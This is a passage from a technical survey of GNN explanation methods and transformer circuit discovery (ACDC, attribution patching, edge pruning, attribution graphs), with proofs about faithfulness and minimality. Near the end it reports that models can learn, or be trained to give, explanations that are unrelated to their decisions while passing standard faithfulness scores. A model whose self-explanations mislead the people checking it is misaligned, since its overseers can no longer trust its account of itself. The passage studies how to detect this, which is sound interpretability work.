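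| Motif list that includes the nitro group | Both nitro groups | 6 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A size limit rules out faithful explanations of models that rely a little on many parts of the input. Suppose a GNN predicts mutagenicity from the size of the molecule, with every atom adding a little. No selection of ten bonds explains that, but a method limited to ten bonds still returns ten, and the result looks like any other explanation. The form of the limit also matters. A penalty per edge, as in GNNExplainer, can exclude a part that the model uses, as it did with the second nitro group at 0.3 per bond. A fixed top $k$ can do the same, or it can include edges that the model ignores.

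Requiring the subgraph to be connected rules out explanations made of separate pieces. The smallest connected subgraph that contains both nitro groups has ten of the twelve atoms, including four ring carbons that don't affect the GNN's output. If the size limit is lower than that, a connected search has to drop one group, and the reader won't learn that the GNN counts them. The constraint does little harm in node classification, because messages reach the node being classified only along edges, so a detached piece can't influence it. Ying and colleagues note that a detached piece can matter when the GNN pools a whole graph, but they still suggest keeping only the largest connected piece in chemistry, where the explanation should be a single functional group. For dinitrobenzene, following that suggestion replaces the best explanation in the table with one of the worst.

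Restricting explanations to a list of motifs excludes any subgraph that contains only part of a motif. If rings are indivisible, the method must include a whole ring or leave it out, even when the GNN responds to only three of the ring's carbons and the nitrogen next to them. Larger fragments, like those from RECAP and BRICS, exclude more subgraphs. An unnamed subgraph that scores higher than a nitro group is never a candidate, so the conflict between faithfulness and readability still exists but doesn't appear in the results. The weighted objective of Verma and colleagues is less restrictive, since it rewards motifs without requiring them.

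A familiar motif also does not guarantee that the reader understands the prediction. In the molecules that Chen, Qiu and colleagues use to illustrate GVEX, the patterns behind both the "mutagen" and "nonmutagen" labels include known toxicophores, substructures that chemists associate with mutagenicity. A chemist could immediately name the toxicophores behind the "nonmutagen" label but would expect them to indicate a mutagen.

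## Selecting a circuit inside the model

A researcher selecting a circuit in a language model first has to decide what counts as a node and what counts as an edge, since the model has no ready-made list of them like a molecule's atoms and bonds. The researcher also has to decide what replaces the parts left out of the circuit. Both decisions affect how large the circuit is and what it means.

### From a model to a graph

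Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and later components read the total. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\Bigl(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the output of component $i$, $f_i$ is the function it computes, and $y_0$ holds the vectors that represent the input tokens. Each $y_j$ in the sum is an edge from $j$ to $i$, so even a component in the first layer can have a direct edge to one in the last. Many methods also split the input of an attention head in three. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, values determine what it copies from them, and each gets its own incoming edges.

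Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The number depends on the model's layout as well as its size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 81,000 edges for Pythia-410m and only 10,000 for the larger Pythia-1b, which has fewer layers and heads. A circuit with 5% of the edges would have about 4,000 edges in Pythia-410m and 500 in Pythia-1b, so percentages are a poor guide to how much a person has to read.

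Heads and MLPs are large units. The same head can do several unrelated jobs, and an edge between two heads shows that information passes between them but not what the information is. Single neurons are smaller, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore use learned features in *Circuit Tracing*. These are units of an extra network trained so that only a few are active at a time and each tends to stand for one recognisable concept. They are unrelated to the node features of a GNN. The extra network may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from the features of one common type of extra network, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

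The smallest unit in use is the single weight. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines an edge as one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. By contrast, one edge between two heads of GPT-2 small runs through matrices with tens of thousands of weights. A circuit with fewer edges is therefore not necessarily a simpler explanation.

### What takes the place of a removed part

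Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resampled ablation (also known as interchange ablation) replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. For resampling, the researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version, such as the sentence about Mary and John with other names.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on the original prompt, 3 on average and 4 on the corrupted prompt. Zero, mean and resampled ablation then change its output by 5, 2 and 1. If each unit of change lowers the model's score by 0.1, and the method removes components that lower the score by less than 0.15, this component stays in the circuit under zero and mean ablation but not under resampled ablation.

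These results differ because zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, including anything that is the same for all inputs, while resampling removes only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts describe one person giving something to another, so a component that detects this behaves the same way on both. Resampling therefore leaves it out of the circuit even if the model can't do the task without it, and nothing in the result shows that it is missing.

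In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer resampling, following an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes them too far from values the model could really produce. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, their method did poorly with resampling and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

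Mean ablation also depends on which inputs go into the average. Gao and colleagues average over the model's pretraining data. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages over examples of the task itself. Whatever those examples have in common remains in the average, so a circuit found this way can leave out the components that detect the task.

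### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues divide the work of finding a circuit into three steps. A researcher picks a behaviour, with prompts and a score for it, then chooses the units, and then removes as many edges as possible. Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the removal. It starts with the full graph, $H = G$, and works backwards from the output. For each edge $w \to v$, it runs the model with that edge carrying its value from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge permanently if

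$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\bigr) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they are identical. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. In one test task, GPT-2 small continues prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

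The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but it guarantees only that the total divergence after $n$ deletions stays below $n\tau$. For 30,000 deletions at $\tau = 0.01$, that bound is 300, which is too loose to be useful, so researchers have to measure the total separately. Conmy and colleagues do this on held-out prompts for one of their tasks and plot the result against the number of edges.

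Testing edges in sequence also leaves out backups like those in GPT-2 small. When either of two edges is enough for the prediction, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the testing order determines which one appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case.

Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC tends to miss heads that push against the correct answer, like the ones Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If the score is the logit difference, removing such a head improves the score, so the deletion looks harmless. KL divergence registers a change in either direction, but even with this metric ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds. A circuit without them is easier to read, but it hides the fact that some parts of the model work against the correct answer.

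### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests, which is slow for a large model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient. Let $e$ be the vector that an edge carries on the original prompt, $e'$ the vector it carries on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ the score, such as the logit difference. Then

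$$L(e \leftarrow e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e L ,$$

where the left side is the change in the score when $e'$ replaces $e$. One run on each prompt gives $e$ and $e'$ for all edges, and a single backward pass gives all the gradients. The method sorts the edges by the absolute value of this estimate and keeps the top $k$. KL divergence doesn't work as the score here. It has its minimum, zero, at the unchanged model, so every gradient is zero there too.

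The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between $e'$ and $e$. For example, an edge might carry a single number $e = 2$, with replacement value $e' = 0$ and score $L(e) = 4e - e^2$. Replacing the edge's value lowers the score from 4 to 0. But the gradient at $e = 2$ is $4 - 2e = 0$, so attribution patching estimates that the replacement has no effect and discards the edge.

The integrated-gradient variant reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. In the form that Wu and Barez give, with the sign reversed so that helpful edges score above zero, it is

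$$a_e = (e - e')^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary attribution patching. In the example, four steps give gradients of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so the edge scores $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. Ten steps give 3.6, closer to the true 4. A real model is less tidy, because moving the input changes every edge together and not in straight lines, so more steps don't guarantee the right answer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a version that moves the activations instead, by applying every patch partially. It then searches for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score.

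A list of top-ranked edges may not form a working circuit, because a high-scoring edge can feed a component whose outgoing edges were all dropped. Some methods therefore start at the output and work backwards, adding an edge only if the component it feeds is already included. This resembles the connectedness rule for input subgraphs, but it excludes less that matters to the prediction, because an edge with no route to the output can't affect it.

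Attribution patching leaves a better record than ACDC of what it discards, because it scores every edge and a reader can see which ones fell just below the cutoff. Studies disagree about whether the scores are good enough. The original paper claims an advantage over ACDC because its circuits agree better with ones people had found by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead measures how much of the model's accuracy the circuit recovers. In models above 160 million parameters, with circuits of equal size, the integrated-gradient variant of attribution patching recovers 2–15% and ACDC recovers 79–99%. A circuit with mostly the right edges can evidently still recover little accuracy if it lacks a few essential ones.

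Finding a circuit for a single prompt, as Wu and Barez try to do, is even harder, because averaging over a dataset dilutes edges that score highly only by accident. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, circuits built from a single sentence about names recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit built from the whole dataset. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase often worked better on the original sentence than the circuit found on that sentence itself, and they based a sampling method on this observation.

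### Edge Pruning: learning a mask over the model

Bhaskar and colleagues apply to a model's edges much the same idea that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer apply to a graph's. Every edge gets a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and each component receives a mixture of original and corrupted activations:

$$y_i = f_i\Bigl(\sum_{j<i} \bigl[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\tilde y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the corrupted prompt, and the sum now includes the token embeddings as $j = 0$. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks to lower the KL divergence from the full model, while a second loss term pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Because every component reads its own mixture, the program has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of one running total, which takes more memory.

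During training, the method samples mask values with the same kind of formula as PGExplainer, but stretches their range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) and then clips them to [0, 1]. Any draw below about 0.08 becomes exactly 0, and any draw above about 0.92 becomes exactly 1, so the model often runs with edges that are fully absent or fully present. After training, a threshold sets each mask to 0 or 1, and Bhaskar and colleagues test the resulting circuit on examples not used in training. GNNExplainer does not include such a test of the subgraph the user receives.

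All the masks change together, so the value of an edge depends on which others are present. This improves on scoring edges separately, although a penalty on size still favors dropping one of two duplicates. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, the circuits the method found for a logic task contain about 0.04% of the edges. That is roughly 1,500, still far too many for a reader to follow in a diagram.

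### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues change the model instead of the search method. They train transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They keep fewer weights as training proceeds, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of others, so the computation for a simple task should be confined to a small part of the model.

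For each task, a learned mask separates the circuit from the rest of the model by switching individual nodes on or off. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The mask values are strictly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs, and a smooth substitute supplies the gradient. Training minimises task error and circuit size together, and yields the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of error.

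One task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the earliest MLP, one neuron responds to quotation marks of either type, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Gao and colleagues report both the 9 edges that the circuit uses and the total of 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. They removed leftover nodes by hand when these had a negligible effect on the task. For another circuit they merged nodes that seemed redundant, and they caution that merging can hide a real mixture of concepts.

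A model this readable requires 100 to 1,000 times more computation than an ordinary model of similar ability, according to a figure cited by Yan and colleagues. A circuit found in this new model also doesn't explain the models people already use. As a preliminary remedy, Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside an existing one, with small networks called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's.

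Yan and colleagues start from the existing weights. They approximate a matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W \approx AB$. For an input vector $h$, the output is then

$$hW \approx \sum_i z_i B_{i,:}\,, \qquad z_i = hA_{:,i}\,,$$

so each unit $i$ reads from a few coordinates, produces one number and writes it to a few others. A circuit is a selection of these units. The difference between $W$ and $AB$ drops out of the explanation, but Yan and colleagues report how much the replacement worsens the model's predictions, and generally compare circuits from different methods only where that figure is nearly equal.

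### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, also leave the original model alone and train a second network to imitate its MLPs. This network is a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

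Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the features' activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on active features, so the transcoder is a surrogate that gives up some accuracy to leave few active features to interpret.

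Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then build a local replacement model. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors, so the output matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would produce it even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

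The attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. Freezing makes the direct effects between them linear. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route between them. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, so the graph accounts for each feature's activity completely on this prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, since nobody knows what produced them. They are nonetheless visible, and a reader can tell when there are too many. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

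Other omissions are not visible in the graph. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. The attribution graph shows only a link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. A circuit made of heads can include the missing step, so the older and coarser units explain this prompt better. By default, the graph also leaves out features that are inactive because something suppressed them, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

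Letting features write to many layers also shortens the graph. On a prompt about capitals, the average path length from input to output was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each imitate one layer. In a similar example with Copenhagen and Denmark, the single-layer version contained a chain of features for the two places that reinforced each other across layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer and lost the reinforcement. If the original model uses that chain, collapsing it makes the graph easier to read but less faithful.

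Features can also be selected for a whole task. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, apply attribution patching to them. The score of a feature $f$ is

$$S(f) = \sum_s \bigl(\Delta a_f\, W_f^{(s)}\bigr)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s} L ,$$

where $\Delta a_f$ is the difference in its activation between the original and corrupted prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is what it writes to location $s$, and $h_s$ is the activation there. The score applies to one token position at a time. A method modelled on ACDC, which tests features singly, gained almost nothing on the names task in Llama-3.2-1B when its budget rose from 50 features to 200: the KL divergence fell only from 1.26 to 1.22. With the gradient score, it fell from 1.33 to 0.85. They concentrate on budgets of up to 200 because, they argue, people struggle to understand circuits of 400 or more.

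### One prompt, from full graph to drawing

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their largest transcoder for this model has 88 active features per token on average, so a prompt of about eight tokens should give roughly 700 feature nodes. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

Pruning comes next. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these values in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

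$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output until they account for 80% of the total, and then does the same for edges with a limit of 98%. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the limits by hand to make the graphs manageable. For a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they give the results of four settings:

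| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph. Discarded nodes count as errors, so the score reflects what pruning removes, but it does not reflect the missing explanation of attention, because attention patterns were never nodes.

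Even a graph of this size is hard to read, so a researcher groups features by hand into labelled supernodes. Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researcher combines them into one supernode. Six more features form a supernode called "say D_", and "say _A" contains only one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also found human-written labels more reliable than automatic ones.

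In the finished graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to boxes for saying each initial in the right position, and from there to "say DAG" and the output. Other boxes represent being inside an acronym and having already written the N. "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show. They test the graph by reversing the activations of a box and checking whether the boxes further along change in the way the arrows indicate. For example, reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens the box for "say DA_".

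They deliberately don't measure whether the parts shown in such a drawing are enough to produce the prediction, because the drawings often leave out features that are necessary but "boring". A completeness score like the 0.70 above therefore describes the pruned graph behind a drawing, and there is no score for the drawing itself, which is what most people will read.

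## What can be proved about small, faithful and readable subgraphs

Proofs about compact subgraphs deal with faithfulness and size, using size as a proxy for readability. Their conclusions depend on how they define faithfulness.

As an invented example, suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions from three components, A = +2, B = +5 and C = −5, and removing a component sets its contribution to zero. The full model outputs 2, and so does A alone. A is therefore a perfect explanation by fidelity−, and no explanation could be smaller. But removing only B changes the output to −3, so B affects the output, and an explanation that shows only A leaves this out.

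### Faithfulness scores that disagree

The verdict on A depends on what the test does to B and C:

| Test of the explanation "A" | Output | Change from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove B and C together | 2 | 0 |
| Remove only B | −3 | 5 |
| Remove only C | 7 | 5 |
| Remove each of B and C with probability ½ | 2, −3, 7 or 2 | 2.5 on average |

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, fit the common scores for GNNs into one template. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$,

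$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\bigl[d(G, G')\bigr], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\bigl[d(G, G')\bigr],$$

where $d(G,G')$ is the difference between the GNN's outputs on the two graphs. The distribution $p_R$ produces altered graphs that still contain all of $R$, and $p_C$ produces graphs in which $R$ itself changes and the rest stays. A faithful explanation has a low first value (it is sufficient) and a high second value (it is necessary). Fidelity− is the case in which $p_R$ always deletes everything outside $R$.

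They prove that the score of an explanation can depend heavily on the choice of alterations. In the worst case, which depends on the GNN and the graph, switching to another $p_R$ or $p_C$ moves the score of the same explanation across the entire range of $d$. In their test on artificial graphs, a switch reversed the order of two self-explaining GNNs. The first scored 81 against the second's 78 before the switch, and 82 against 84 after it. Those gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

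Azzolin and colleagues prove that fidelity+ and two related scores never depend on the number of irrelevant edges in an explanation. For example, in a one-layer GNN that classifies the first node in a chain, only the first edge can affect the answer, because one layer passes messages one step. An explanation with that edge alone and an explanation with the first ten edges get the same fidelity+, since deleting either one cuts the node off from its neighbour. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation at random instead. Deleting one edge always removes the relevant edge from the one-edge explanation, but removes it only one time in ten from the ten-edge explanation. When they enlarged a model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, a randomised version of fidelity+ rose only from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

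### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They then prove that for one class of GNNs this standard is useless. The class consists of injective GNNs, which give different internal vectors to any two neighbourhoods that differ. Researchers value this property because a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. For binary classification, with tests that only delete things, the result is:

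- When an injective GNN with $L$ layers classifies a node from its neighbours' messages, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within $L$ steps of that node.
- When it classifies a whole graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph.

If every change to the input changes the GNN's output, a faithful explanation can't leave out any part of the input. The explanation is then the same whatever the GNN has learned, so it gives no information about the model.

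The proof relies on counting every change, however small. If deleting an atom moves the probability from 0.9000 to 0.8999, the atom belongs in a strictly faithful explanation. A user who tolerates changes of 0.01 can leave it out. Azzolin and colleagues accept that explanations can be smaller and more informative if they only have to be faithful enough. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful ten-atom explanation, but it means someone has to choose the tolerance. The theorem also doesn't apply to GNNs that completely ignore parts of their input, such as the invented GNN that responds only to complete nitro groups. For dinitrobenzene, the six atoms in the two nitro groups form a strictly faithful explanation of that GNN's output.

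Self-explaining GNNs are another exception in theory, but in practice information from outside the explanation often affects the prediction. Many selectors give unwanted edges a low weight instead of zero, and many models average over all nodes at the end, including those outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues tried to prevent this in existing models. Averaging only over the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing unwanted weights to exactly zero helped one model but cut another's accuracy on artificial graphs from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

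A proof shows that even if a selector always finds exactly the part of the graph that determines the true label, the prediction can still vary with the rest of the graph unless the subgraph is also strictly sufficient. An explanation can therefore match expert knowledge perfectly even when the model relies partly on the rest of the graph.

### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

If strict faithfulness asks for too much, one could ask only for the smallest subgraph that leads to the same label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that several popular self-explaining GNNs aim for exactly this. They assume that the classifier gives the true label for any graph it receives, that the whole model is never wrong, and that the selector makes a clear yes-or-no choice about every edge. Under these assumptions, the training loss reaches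 its minimum if and only if the selector always returns a subgraph $R$ with

$$g(R) = g(G) \quad \text{and no } R' \subseteq G \text{ such that } |R'| < |R| \text{ and } g(R') = g(G),$$

where $g$ is the predicted label. They call such subgraphs trivial explanations.

A stricter test, taken from logic, is whether $R$ is a prime implicant. The label must stay the same for $R$ and for every graph between $R$ and $G$, and no smaller part of $R$ may have this property. Component A in the cancellation example would pass the earlier test but not this one, because adding B changes the output to 7.

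Two simple classifiers show how much the difference matters. One outputs yes if a graph has at least one edge, and the other outputs yes if no node is isolated. Both output yes for a triangle. For both, the trivial explanation is a single edge with its two end nodes, since that subgraph has an edge and no isolated node. For the second classifier, though, the single edge is not a prime implicant, because adding the third node without its edges leaves that node isolated and changes the output to no. Its prime implicants are pairs of edges, which together reach all three nodes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so no number of these explanations would let a reader tell the classifiers apart.

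If a classifier outputs yes whenever a certain motif is present, however, every trivial explanation of a yes is also a prime implicant. This result is the best theoretical support for using small subgraphs to explain models such as a GNN that detects nitro groups. Explanations of a no are less useful. A single atom cannot contain a nitro group, so any atom is a smallest subgraph with the label "not mutagenic".

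Even for motifs, the smallest explanation can have a faithfulness score of zero. If the invented GNN has a cutoff of 0.5 for "mutagenic", one nitro group of dinitrobenzene is both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant, but its necessity is zero because the other group is enough to keep the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation has nonzero necessity only if it overlaps every prime implicant in the graph. For the classifier that looks for any edge, each edge is a prime implicant, so an explanation must include every edge to have nonzero necessity.

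The same molecule now has perfect explanations of three sizes. Keeping the label takes three atoms, and accounting for the probability takes six. If the GNN were injective, a perfect explanation would need all twelve. A chemist would probably find the three-atom explanation the easiest to read, but it leaves out the second nitro group, which raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90.

Prime implicants are not a general solution either, because they can be very large. For the classifier that checks for isolated nodes, every prime implicant must include at least one edge at each node, which takes at least 15 edges in a graph of 30 nodes. Finding or checking a prime implicant can also require running the model on every possible subgraph.

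Azzolin and colleagues suggest adding a simple linear rule based on node features to a self-explaining GNN, so that the subgraph doesn't have to explain everything. The model learns how much to use each part. When the task was to decide whether a graph had more red or blue nodes, the model relied on the rule. Its accuracy stayed at about 100% without the subgraph part and fell to 50% without the rule. A reader can easily understand "more red than blue" but would hardly get it from a drawing of some red and blue nodes.

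### Perfect predictions with an unrelated explanation

The theorem about trivial explanations assumes a classifier that gives the true label for any fragment. In practice, the selector and the classifier can learn a code instead, like the earlier one with oxygen and carbon atoms. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) that such a code can be an optimal solution.

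One example uses graphs with varying numbers of red and blue nodes, where the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so their presence gives no information about the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes and output the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which class green and violet each stand for. The model is always right, but its explanation is always a single node that has nothing to do with the decision. Another model could swap green and violet and be equally accurate.

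In general, the theorem requires one node per class that appears in every graph, a true label that depends only on the graph, and a selector that makes clear yes-or-no choices. Under these conditions, five published types of self-explaining GNN can reach the lowest possible loss with such an explanation. The result also holds when the signal is a larger subgraph instead of a single node.

The usual scores can be good even when this problem is present. Suppose a graph has five red and three blue nodes, and the model gives the green node as its explanation. If the test keeps only that node, no red or blue nodes remain. The selector handles this tie the same way as a red majority, so it picks the green node again, the prediction stays the same, and fidelity− is perfect. Deleting edges instead doesn't reveal the problem, since the model only counts nodes. Deleting the green node removes the classifier's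 signal and can change the prediction, which makes fidelity+ look good too.

Deleting three of the red nodes does reveal the problem. The blue nodes are then in the majority, and the prediction changes even though the explanation is still in the graph. Azzolin and colleagues turn this into a test, which looks for the largest change over all graphs between the explanation and the full input:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr),$$

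where $f$ is the whole model, selector and classifier together. It closely resembles the condition for a prime implicant. Trying every $G'$ would take too long, so they try a limited number, and an explanation that passes may still be unrelated to the decision. The test can also reject a faithful explanation if the model reacts oddly to an unfamiliar graph, and it doesn't detect irrelevant nodes that accompany the relevant ones.

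The theorem proves that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Azzolin and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured small explanations. Two models, SMGNN and DIR, gave green and violet nodes as explanations while classifying 98.9% and 98.0% of the coloured graphs correctly. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN highlighted background pixels and classified 87% of the digits correctly. The new test rejected 99.5% of those explanations, while a test based on fidelity− rejected 69%. On film reviews, however, SMGNN picked out emotional words, and the new test rejected only 4% of its explanations. Another model, GSAT, correctly picked out the digits. Strong pressure towards small explanations therefore carries a real risk of producing unrelated ones, but does not always do so. Someone who controls a model's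 training can also plant such explanations.

### What it takes to find the smallest circuit

For circuits, one difficulty is deciding what "smallest" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, each for a circuit that already passes some test of faithfulness:

| Grade | Guarantee | Number of faithfulness tests for $n$ components |
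|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks the circuit | About $\log n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Up to about $n^2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | About $n$, under the condition below |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Impractically many in the worst case |

In the cancellation example, the complete set of A, B and C is locally minimal. Removing A gives 0, removing B gives −3 and removing C gives 7, while the full model gives 2. A method that removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would stop immediately and return the whole model. It would miss that A alone gives 2, because reaching A requires removing B and C together. Hadad and colleagues give a similar example with six logic components, where three form a locally minimal circuit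 although one of them is enough.

Removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The cancellation example violates this condition, since A alone is faithful but A with B is not. Hadad and colleagues construct a monotonic test. It requires the circuit to match the model over a continuous range of inputs, for every value that the removed components could take over an input range at least as wide. They also need to assume that any value of one component can occur together with any value of another.

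That assumption can fail, for example when C always equals −B in the real model. If the test uses only values that occur together, A passes, because B and C cancel whatever their size. Adding B makes it fail, because B keeps its value of 5 while C might take a value of −4 from another input, which gives 3. So the test isn't monotonic. If the test allows all combinations, A also fails, and only the full model passes. The guarantee then holds, but it depends on combinations of B and C that the model never produces. A is the better explanation if the user wants to know what determines the output, and the full set is better if they want to know everything that contributes to it.

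To apply such tests, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close for all inputs in a small neighbourhood. In CIFAR-10 image classifiers, only 46.5% of circuits found by ordinary sampling matched the model throughout the neighbourhood, while all those found with the verifier did. The verified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest current models, and the proof covers only small changes to particular images, not the whole task.

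Finding a small circuit that matches a network's output is computationally hard, and faster software would not change that. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons, like the MLPs in a transformer. Deciding whether such a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a candidate then means ruling out every input on which it might fail.

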